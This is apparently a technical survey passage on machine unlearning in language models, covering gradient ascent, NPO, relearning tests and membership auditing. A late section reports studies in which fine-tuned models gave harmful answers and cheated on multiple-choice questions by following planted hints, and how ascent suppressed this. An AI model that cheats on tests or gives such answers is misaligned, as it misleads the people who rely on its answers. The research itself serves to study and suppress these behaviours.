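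Training on a replacement answer can also help. If a developer combines ascent on one token with equally strong descent on another in the same context, the pushes on all other tokens cancel exactly. But the retained data in descent-ascent usually come from different contexts, so the pushes do not cancel. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that, in a toy model with 16 tokens, equal amounts of ascent and descent on random sequences still concentrated probability on a few tokens.

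### A loss with no maximum

Gradient ascent can raise the loss indefinitely because −log p grows without bound as p approaches zero, whereas ordinary training cannot take the loss below zero. In the three-token example, each step after the tenth lowers the target's logit by about 1 and raises the runner-up's by about 1, so the loss keeps rising by about 2 per step and reaches 28.8 by step 20.

A network can produce ever larger logits only if something inside it grows. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, worked out what this implies for a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers that each multiply their input by a matrix of weights and apply a simple nonlinear function. Language models contain many such stacks. Let m be the largest amount by which another token's logit exceeds the target's, and C the number of tokens. Then

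m ≤ loss ≤ log(1 + C e^m)

so the loss can grow without limit only if m does. The logits are the product of the last layer's weights and the output of the layer before it. If that output stays bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If it does not, the gradient of the last layer's weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps.

Depth makes the growth faster. Suppose m is a single weight w, which starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. At full strength, ascent adds 0.1 per step, so w reaches 11 after 100 steps. If m is instead the product of two weights that both start at 1, each weight's gradient equals the other weight, so both grow by 10% per step and reach about 13,800 after 100 steps.

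The theorems assume that the loss goes to infinity, so they do not prove that ascent will take it there. They also leave out attention and the normalisation that many language models apply before the last layer. That normalisation keeps the last layer's input bounded. If the developer freezes the normalisation and the last layer, the logits and the loss are also bounded, though both can still become very large.

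Another theorem extends the result on gradient growth to earlier layers, but its proof has a gap. The theorem assumes only that the layers in between never reduce a gradient to zero, while the proof needs a fixed limit on how much they can shrink it.

Garg and colleagues also measured the growth while running descent-ascent on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, using *adapters*, small trainable matrices whose product the model adds to its frozen weights. On TOFU, the size of the gradient reached about 100,000 within 1,000 steps. When they passed the product of the adapter matrices through a sine function, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1, the size of the gradient stayed between about 10 and 100.

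TOFU's main measure of forgetting, *forget quality*, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one on the forget set. A value below 0.05 conventionally means that the test can tell the two apart. *Utility* combines scores on retained and general questions. With 10% of the data to forget, the results for Phi-1.5 were:

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Word overlap with forgotten answers |
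|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Ascent, all weights | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Descent-ascent, all weights | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| NPO, all weights | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Descent-ascent, ordinary adapters | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Descent-ascent, sine adapters | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Plain ascent has poor forget quality because it breaks the model, not because the model still recites the answers. Its word overlap is 0.01, far below the retrained model's 0.43. The sine adapters preserved utility and passed the test, which suggests that unbounded growth caused most of the problem in this experiment, but their word overlap was still only half the retrained model's.

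For a 70-billion-parameter model, the paper reports forget-quality scores of 0.85 to 0.92 in its text but 0.42 to 0.48 in its table, so its reporting calls for some caution.

### Negative preference optimization

NPO changes the loss instead of the network. For a prompt x and an answer y to forget, it minimises

(2/β) log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_o(y|x))^β)

where π_θ and π_o are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the answer, and β is a positive constant. Writing r for the ratio of the two probabilities, the update is the ascent update multiplied by

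W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so W is also 1 and NPO is identical to ascent. With β = 0.1, W falls to 0.54 once the answer's log probability has dropped by 10, to 0.013 after a drop of 50, and to 0.00009 after a drop of 100.

NPO still has no end point, but it slows down as the log probability falls. Suppose a step at full strength lowers the log probability by 2, as in the three-token example. Ascent then takes 50 steps to lower it by 100 and 100 steps to lower it by 200. NPO takes about 55,000 steps to lower it by 100 and about 1.2 billion to lower it by 200.

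In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. At the time, existing methods struggled to forget 10% of the TOFU dataset, and NPO was the first to get reasonable results when forgetting 50%.

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) later noted that the weight does little to moderate the early updates. They also argued that measuring progress against the original model divides the unlearning effort badly between examples that are easy to forget and those that are hard to forget.

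The fading push can also stop NPO too soon. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in log probability between the correct token and the most likely other token at the position in each answer where the model was least certain. They applied 14 methods to Llama models of three sizes, and in 41 of the 42 cases the average gap stayed above the retrained model's. The exception was descent-ascent on the 8-billion-parameter model, which had lost its general abilities.

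In a separate test, plain ascent drove the gap towards minus infinity and destroyed the model's utility within tens of steps. This is another instance of the missing-targets problem, since NPO tends to stop before it reaches the retrained model's predictions and ascent goes past them. However, weakening updates cannot fully explain the 41 cases, because the updates do not weaken in some of the 14 methods, including descent-ascent.

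### An early success

In 2022, Jang and colleagues reported that ascent did little damage to their larger models. They used it to make GPT-Neo models forget 32 passages of 200 tokens each, which the models could largely recite. They stopped when two measures of memorisation fell below their averages on 10,000 passages the models had never seen. One measure was the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, and the other was how much of a passage it could reproduce from the opening.

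| Parameters | Tokens predicted correctly | Accuracy on nine benchmarks | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The stopping rule partly explains this success. Scores on unseen text approximate a retrained model's, so the rule gave ascent a rough target, though only for the average passage and only for word-for-word recall. In the researchers' example, a model that had recited a publisher's list of addresses produced rambling text about "level one" and "level two" after unlearning.

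The damage depended on how much text the model was made to forget at once and on the subject of that text. Forgetting 128 passages at once caused substantial damage at every model size, while forgetting the same passages in four successive groups of 32 caused almost none. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ten passes of ascent on eight passages reduced average benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points for company emails and by 4.5 points for patent descriptions.

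### Results on TOFU and MUSE

Later tests with larger forget sets had worse results. Li and colleagues tested a Llama model after plain ascent on 10% of TOFU. When asked about an author's parents, it repeated the word "always". This answer received a perfect score of zero on all three of the benchmark's forgetting measures.

Their main comparison covers descent-ascent and other methods with a retain term. The forgetting score below combines four measures of memorisation, and higher means that the model remembers less. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were:

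| Model | Forgetting (10% of data) | Utility (10%) | Forgetting (1% of data) | Utility (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Retrained | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Descent-ascent | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Unlearning the model's own likely answers too | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Descent-ascent reduced the model's utility by a quarter when the forget set was 10% of the data. With a forget set of only 1%, it did little damage, but both it and NPO fell well short of the retrained model's forgetting score.

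MUSE is a benchmark in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has to forget a set of BBC news articles. Its scores separate word-for-word recall from knowledge of what the articles reported. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, reproduce these results from an earlier comparison:

| Model | Word-for-word recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
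|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Descent-ascent | 4.9 | 27.5 | 6.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The model scored zero after ascent and after NPO alone because it could no longer answer anything. NPO with a retain term produced the pattern we would expect from squeezing, in which the model had almost stopped reciting the articles but still knew most of what they reported. In Garg and colleagues' test of sine adapters on MUSE, the model kept a retained-knowledge score of 42.1, but its score for knowledge of the forget set fell to 5.2, far below the retrained model's 33.1.

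Broken models can also appear to admit ignorance. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) added an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Models unlearned with ascent-type methods, including NPO, chose it unusually often. They still chose it when its text was replaced with a sentence about liking the weather in California. When the option appeared in random positions, the models chose it at about the rate expected by chance, so they had been favouring a position in the list of answers.

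### Adding safe text

Pang and colleagues tried to stabilise ascent with a method they call Smoothed Gradient Ascent. For each passage to forget, they selected or generated several harmless texts for the model to learn, usually on similar subjects, and trained on the whole group with a *smoothing rate* that sets the weight of each part. Unlike descent-ascent, the method matches the additional text to each passage.

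In one test, models were trained to forget parts of a Harry Potter novel. Pang and colleagues report the models' *perplexity* on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000.

| Model | OPT, 2.7B | Llama 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.6 | 9.0 |
| Plain ascent | 1.1 × 10⁷¹ | 47.3 |
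| Smoothed ascent, lowest perplexity | 6.7 × 10⁵ | 11.5 |

The figure for plain ascent on OPT corresponds to an average loss of about 164 per token. Uniform guessing would give a loss of only 10.8, so the model must have been almost certain of wrong tokens, which is what runaway logits would cause. The damage had spread to ordinary text unrelated to Harry Potter.

Smoothing repaired most of the damage to Llama 2, whose average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 50.9% after plain ascent to 56.8%, slightly above the original 56.2%. At that setting, the model was slightly further from the retrained model on the forget set than it was after plain ascent. OPT still did worse than uniform guessing after smoothing. On MUSE, smoothing raised the score for retained knowledge only from 0 to 1.9. Pang and colleagues count this as meeting the benchmark's criterion because it is above zero, but the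 retrained model scores 55.0.

### What the usual repairs leave

Early stopping prevents collapse by ending the run while the loss is still moderate. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes that developers typically limit ascent to a few passes for this reason, but they still have to choose which pass to stop at. According to Garg and colleagues, published TOFU scores for ascent come from stopping early and keeping the best checkpoint. If the developer picks that checkpoint by forget quality, the choice depends on a retrained model, as it did for the image classifiers.

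Smaller steps follow nearly the same path more slowly. They reduce the error from large jumps and give the developer more chances to stop, but the loss still has no maximum. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) keeps ascent stable by using a smaller learning rate on the forget set than on the retain set. This slows ascent and also gives it less weight relative to training on the retain set.

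A retain term counteracts ascent wherever forgetting raises the loss on retained data. It has no such effect on predictions that only the forget set affects, such as the name of a character who appears in no other book, so the loss on them can keep growing however small the weight on ascent. The retained examples also protect only the abilities they exercise. In Li and colleagues' test on hazardous knowledge, descent-ascent reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 58% to 43%.

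### How much of the failure is instability

The three-token model shows that ascent can diverge even when training is reversible. The model's only weights are its logits, and the curvature of its loss never exceeds 1/2. By the theorem of Lee and colleagues, every training step with a learning rate below 2 therefore has a unique inverse. The example used a learning rate of 1, so a developer could undo its training exactly.

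In real models, comparing descent-ascent with NPO gives a rough estimate of how much damage comes from ascent's unbounded objective, since Li and colleagues used a retain term with both. When the models had to forget 10% of TOFU, NPO avoided about 83% of descent-ascent's utility loss in the 8-billion-parameter model, 61% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 13% in the 1-billion-parameter model. It also achieved better forgetting scores in all three. These percentages are approximate because the methods differ in other ways and the scores are rounded. They suggest that instability causes most of the damage in the two larger models, while other causes, such as the overlap between forget and retain sets that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues emphasise, matter more in the smallest.

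Instability explains less of the mismatch with the retrained model. When Pang and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 forget 1% of TOFU with plain ascent, the model's utility fell only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. Its forget quality was still just 0.007, which means it was easy to distinguish from a retrained model even though it had not collapsed.

Instability is least able to explain why knowledge survives. Li and colleagues found the paraphrases in the output of a model that was still producing fluent sentences, and under plain ascent the same paraphrases became unlikely only once the model was breaking down.

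## Whether the knowledge is still in the weights afterwards

Step (5) of the argument, that the knowledge remains in the weights, is supposed to follow from step (4), that ascent does not reach the retrained model. The one-weight model shows why this inference fails.

### From a mismatch to hidden knowledge

Suppose the model trains on the number 1 and on a second number x, which the developer later has to forget. Training takes w to the average, (1 + x)/2. A single ascent step on x with a learning rate of 0.5 then gives

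w + 0.5 × 2(w − x) = 2w − x = 1

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and is trained by squared error on two numbers, x and 1, so that w settles at their average. Retraining from scratch on the 1 alone gives w = 1 whatever x was, so nobody can work out x from the result. If the developer instead runs twenty steps of gradient ascent on x with a learning rate of 0.1, w ends up at about −35 if x was 3, and at about −72 if x was 5. The model's output is now useless, but anyone who knows the retained number and the training settings can still calculate x. Resetting w to 0 would remove every trace of x, but it would also remove what the model learned from the 1.

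Both −35 and 0 differ from the retrained weight, but only −35 reveals the forgotten number, so a mismatch alone does not show that information remains. Matching outputs don't show that the information is gone, either. The celebrity classifier quickly relearned the forgotten face even though its outputs matched.

Step (5) therefore needs its own evidence. *SoK* reports growing doubt about whether ascent and its variants remove knowledge or only suppress it. Nobody can compute a forgotten sentence directly from a language model's weights, so researchers mostly rely on relearning tests.

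### What a relearning test has to rule out

Suppose a developer uses ascent to make a model forget that an invented author was born on 4 March. A researcher then trains the model briefly on that fact, and it gives the right date again. This is weak evidence that the date was still in the weights, because a model that had never heard of the author would also learn it. Learning it quickly is only slightly stronger evidence, since a capable model may need just one or two examples, and retained facts, such as the author's star sign, may narrow down the answer. Ascent may also have damaged the model's general ability to answer questions, and the training may have repaired that ability without recovering a stored date.

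The researcher therefore needs to give a retrained model the same training. Only the unlearned model's advantage over it counts as evidence of hidden knowledge. If ascent has badly damaged the model, another useful control is a retrained model put through the same ascent, which has roughly the same damage but never had the knowledge. Mandal and Gottwald's relearning test on image generators did include a retrained model.

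Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for remaining knowledge in a way that made it less likely that retraining would simply teach the facts again. They split the forgotten facts into two groups, retrained unlearned models on one group, and tested them on the other. They chose facts that couldn't be guessed from one another, such as the birthdays of unrelated people. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. This is strong evidence that the knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed, though it concerns the unlearning methods of the time in general rather than plain gradient ascent. Deeb and Roger also found signs that tests on facts added by fine-tuning overestimate how well unlearning holds up.

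Another approach measures the whole course of relearning. Earlier studies had timed it in seconds. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* instead adds up how far the loss on the forget set remains above its minimum:

delay = Σ (loss after t relearning steps − lowest reachable loss), for t from 0 to K

The paper proves that, for gradient descent on a convex loss with a suitable step size, the delay is at most the initial excess loss times the condition number. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, and a high value means slow convergence.

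The bound also shows a weakness of the measure. Ascent raises the starting loss by design, so it can lengthen the delay even if no information has left the weights. If every relearning step removes 10% of the excess loss, a model that starts 1 above the minimum has a total delay of 10, and one that starts 8 above it has a delay of 80. A retrained model that starts 4 above the minimum would have a delay of 40. The paper aims for the longest possible delay, but a model with a delay of 80 is further from this retrained model than one with a delay of 40.

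### Which runs of ascent could be reversed

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested how easily further training undoes ascent of different strengths. They trained Yi-6B to forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, and Qwen2.5-7B to forget material from a collection of mathematics problems. They used six unlearning methods: plain ascent, two versions of ascent with a retain term, NPO with and without a retain term, and training on random labels. Some models received one unlearning request and others up to 100 in succession.

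After a single unlearning request, the researchers trained each model for one pass over the forget set. After a series of requests, they tried training on the combined forget sets, on retained data and on unrelated text. They call forgetting reversible if the scores return to about their original level.

Before plain gradient ascent, Yi-6B predicted 78.9% of tokens correctly in the forget set and 65.5% in the retain set.

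| Learning rate | Requests | Forget set, after ascent → after relearning | Retain set, after ascent → after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 1 | 60.3 → 76.9 | 50.9 → 65.5 |
| 0.000003 | 100 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 36.3 → 70.5 | 36.1 → 58.7 |
| 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |

A hundred unlearning requests at a low learning rate left the model nearly useless, but relearning restored it. At the highest rate, relearning mostly reversed the damage from six requests but not from a hundred, even with a retain term added to ascent. NPO did less damage at the same setting. The model's score on the forget set fell to 37.8%, and relearning raised it to 57.0%.

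Qwen2.5-7B recovered less readily than Yi-6B. It originally scored 80.1% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, and plain ascent reduced that to zero in all four set-ups. After six requests, relearning brought the score back to 83.2% at a learning rate of 0.000003 and to 77.8% at 0.000005, but only to 1.1% at 0.00003. After 100 requests at 0.000005, a setting from which Yi-6B had recovered, the score stayed at zero. The two experiments used different models, data and tests, so they don't show why recovery failed sooner in Qwen2.5-7B.

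The recoveries are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the paper's title suggests. In the single-request runs, the relearning data were the forgotten texts, and the comparison did not include a model that had never seen them. After the same training, such a model might also have scored near 77%. Much of the gain could also have come from repairing the model's general abilities. In the first row of the table, accuracy rose by 16.6 points on the forget set and by 14.6 points on the retain set, though the relearning data contained only the forget set.

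The rise on the retain set means that ascent must have suppressed much of the model's general ability without erasing it, since training on the forgotten texts could hardly have taught the model to predict the retained ones.

Some models ended up slightly better on the forget set than the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can act like data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training examples. A simpler explanation is that these models had extra training on the texts in the test. Giving the original model the same extra training would help decide between the two explanations.

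### What the internal measurements show

Xu and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They used four measures:

- PCA similarity finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary most, and compares that direction before and after unlearning.
- PCA shift gives the distance that the average activation has moved along it.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1.
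- Fisher information averages the squared gradient for each weight, which indicates how sensitive the predictions are to it.

With gentle ascent, the measures stayed close to their original values or returned to them after relearning. At the highest learning rate with many requests, the measures changed greatly across many layers and did not recover. Shankar and colleagues' claim that ascent leaves representations "largely intact" therefore holds only for some strengths of ascent.

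Training on retained text, or even unrelated text, restored the model's internal structure almost as well as training on the forgotten texts did. Xu and colleagues conclude that ascent had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it. The result supports that conclusion for the model's general structure but is weak evidence about individual texts. A model retrained without a few thousand passages would probably also process ordinary text much as the original does, so CKA would probably be near 1 whether or not the passages are still in the weights. A more direct test would be to train the unlearned model on unrelated text and check whether it then predicts the forgotten passages better than a model retrained without them.

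The researchers also offer a theory, in which the change in the network's output is a sum of terms, one for every combination of layers that unlearning has altered. If only a few layers change slightly, the simplest terms dominate, and the researchers call the result reversible. If many layers change, the terms involving several layers build up and the damage becomes irreversible. The first case helps to explain how a small change near the output can ruin a model's accuracy while leaving its earlier layers intact. But the sum describes only how far the output has moved, so it doesn't establish whether later training could move it back.

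### When relearning fails

Relearning can fail because ascent has damaged the model's ability to learn, whether or not the knowledge is gone. In the harshest run on Yi-6B, the model predicted only 2.1% of the forgotten tokens correctly even after training on those very texts. A healthy model that had never seen them would have done far better, so this model could no longer learn normally. Such severe damage probably destroyed a good deal of knowledge, but the relearning test can't establish how much.

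Xu and colleagues use the term "irreversible forgetting" only for a lasting loss confined to the forget set. None of the plain gradient ascent runs in their main results met that standard, because whenever the loss was lasting, the model had also lost its other abilities.

The relearning tests by Yin and colleagues need similarly careful interpretation. On TOFU, they used small adapters to train unlearned models on 20 of the 400 forgotten answers, then measured the word overlap between the models' answers to other forgotten questions and the correct answers. Testing on different questions prevents a model from scoring well just by memorising the 20 answers, though several questions may concern the same author.

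The only scored run of plain ascent appears to have been applied on top of another unlearning method. Its word overlap was 0.000 before relearning and 0.040 afterwards. Descent-ascent on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached a word overlap of 0.309 after one relearning example, 0.363 after five and 0.429 after 20, with no further gain after 100 (0.427).

Yin and colleagues count 0.429 as a substantial recovery, but in tests by Garg and colleagues, a retrained Phi-1.5 model scored 0.43 on the same benchmark without ever having seen the answers. A model can do this partly because answers often repeat words from the question. The two models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that descent-ascent may have recovered only the ability to write a plausible answer. The score after plain ascent, 0.040, is so low that it suggests the model was broken.

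The outcome also depends on how the researchers try to recover the knowledge. In one variant, they left the weights unchanged and trained a prefix of 100 artificial tokens to put before each question. The overlap was only 0.031 for descent-ascent and 0.441 for SimNPO, although the two methods scored similarly when the researchers used adapters. Passing one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a method removed the knowledge.

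On MUSE, relearning recovered nothing from the descent-ascent model, whose overlap fell from 0.088 to 0.052 after training on 20 examples. The knowledge may have been gone, 20 examples may have been too few, or the model may have been too damaged to learn from them.

Across the methods that Yin and colleagues compared, the margin, or gap in log probability between the correct token and its strongest competitor, predicted how much a model would recover. Models with higher margins after unlearning recovered more, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 for the three model sizes. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed exactly.)

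They used this result to design an extra training stage that keeps pushing the margin down after other methods have stopped. It made the forgotten facts harder to relearn, lowering the average overlap after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18, but it also reduced utility from 0.27 to 0.11. It left the average margin of the 1-billion-parameter models about 31 below the retrained model's, so they do not resemble a model that never learned the facts.

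### A behaviour that the control never had

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) seems to include the missing control. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on code with security flaws, after which it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions in 29.5% of cases. They tried to suppress this behaviour in several ways, then trained the models on the flawed code again to see how fast the behaviour returned.

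One of the methods was ascent on the flawed code, combined with training on retained examples. The paper's results also have a row labelled "Base". It starts at 1.45%, so it appears to describe the original model, before any training on the flawed code. The percentages of harmful answers were:

| Examples of flawed code | Original model | After ascent with a retain term | After fine-tuning on safe answers |
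|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| 2,000 | 13.31 | 9.41 | 7.21 |
| 6,000 | 19.11 | 10.68 | 10.48 |
| 12,000 | 24.21 | 11.59 | 11.41 |
| 18,000 | 26.52 | 14.09 | 14.82 |

The effect of ascent wore off steadily, and the rate of harmful answers more than tripled. But the original model (first column), which had never had the behaviour, acquired it much faster. The test therefore provides no sign that anything hidden, such as suppressed behaviour, made relearning easier after ascent.

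Ascent had not returned the model to its original state either, since the treated model was harder to train on the flawed code than the original was. This may be due partly to the retained examples and partly to ascent itself, which had made the flawed code less likely, so further training first had to reverse that change.

These results are about a tendency, which many different weight settings can produce. They don't show whether a particular fact, such as an author's birthday, would survive the same treatment.

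In a variant, He and colleagues ran ascent on the model's own harmful answers. Immediately afterwards, the rate of harmful answers was 32.1%, slightly higher than before ascent. It fell to 12.7% after training on 2,000 examples of flawed code, then rose to 23.1% after 18,000. Relearning does not easily explain the initial fall. Ascent may have disrupted the model, and the first examples may have partly repaired it.

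Another experiment used models that cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. In Qwen3-4B, ascent with a retain term reduced the cheating rate from 71.9% to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so it had stopped cheating without going back to solving them. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell only from 70.3% to 44.7%. In a footnote, He and colleagues say that ascent made the answers incoherent, that further training on the cheating examples restored normal ability, and that cheating then increased with the number of examples. They give no figures for this.

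### Traces of having been in the training data

Auditing tests whether someone can tell from the finished model which examples it was made to unlearn. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) choose a random half of a pool of candidate examples and train a model on them together with the retained data. They then apply unlearning to that half, and an auditor tries to guess from the resulting model which candidates were in it. The auditor relies on earlier practice runs, which indicate how the model's predictions differ depending on whether a candidate was in the unlearned half.

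After perfect unlearning, the auditor would guess correctly half the time. A higher rate means the model still depends on the examples it was meant to forget. The researchers convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on the ε of certified unlearning, with δ set to zero.

They tested ascent by running it for two passes through the forget set and then fine-tuning on retained data. One model was a small network that predicted Shakespeare's plays character by character and had to forget the lines of some roles. The other classified the photographs in CIFAR-100. There, the forget set was either a random selection or came mostly from classes that the retained data lacked. The lower bounds on ε were:

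| Method | Shakespeare | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, then fine-tuning on retained data | 0.17 | 79.5 | 86 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data only | 16.06 | 81.5 | 84 |
| One step using the Hessian | 4.18 | 142.5 | 10 |

On Shakespeare, ascent removed nearly all the traces that fine-tuning alone had left. On CIFAR-100, it made almost no difference, perhaps partly because only two of the 50 passes used ascent. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the auditor made 3,000 guesses per run about the photographs and only 100 about the plays. Rewind-to-delete and another certified method had very small bounds.

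Stronger ascent generally left fewer traces. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested a form of descent-ascent that alternated between retained and forgotten data. When the forgotten photographs came from separate classes, the bound was 0 with one retained-data step between ascent steps, 18 with two, and 66 with four.

Even a bound of 79.5 could come from a change of only about 4% in the odds for each photograph, because it applies to the whole forget set of about 2,250. A bound of 0.17 means only that this auditor detected little, and a better one might detect more.

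The audits are good evidence on step (4), because they detect a difference from retraining that depends on the forget set. They are weaker evidence on step (5), because learning that a photograph was in the training set is different from recovering the photograph. In the harshest run by Xu and colleagues, for example, relearning raised the AUC of a membership inference attack to 0.745, above the original 0.708, even though the model predicted almost none of the forgotten text.

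Ascent can also leave its own trace. In the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, plain ascent lowered the attack's AUC from 0.993 to between 0.009 and 0.059. Guessing would give 0.5, and as Yin and colleagues point out, an attack with an AUC far below that is as informative as one equally far above it, because the attacker can reverse the guesses. Xu and colleagues treat lower values as a sign of unlearning, but ascent had made the forgotten texts so improbable that they stood out from texts the model had never seen.
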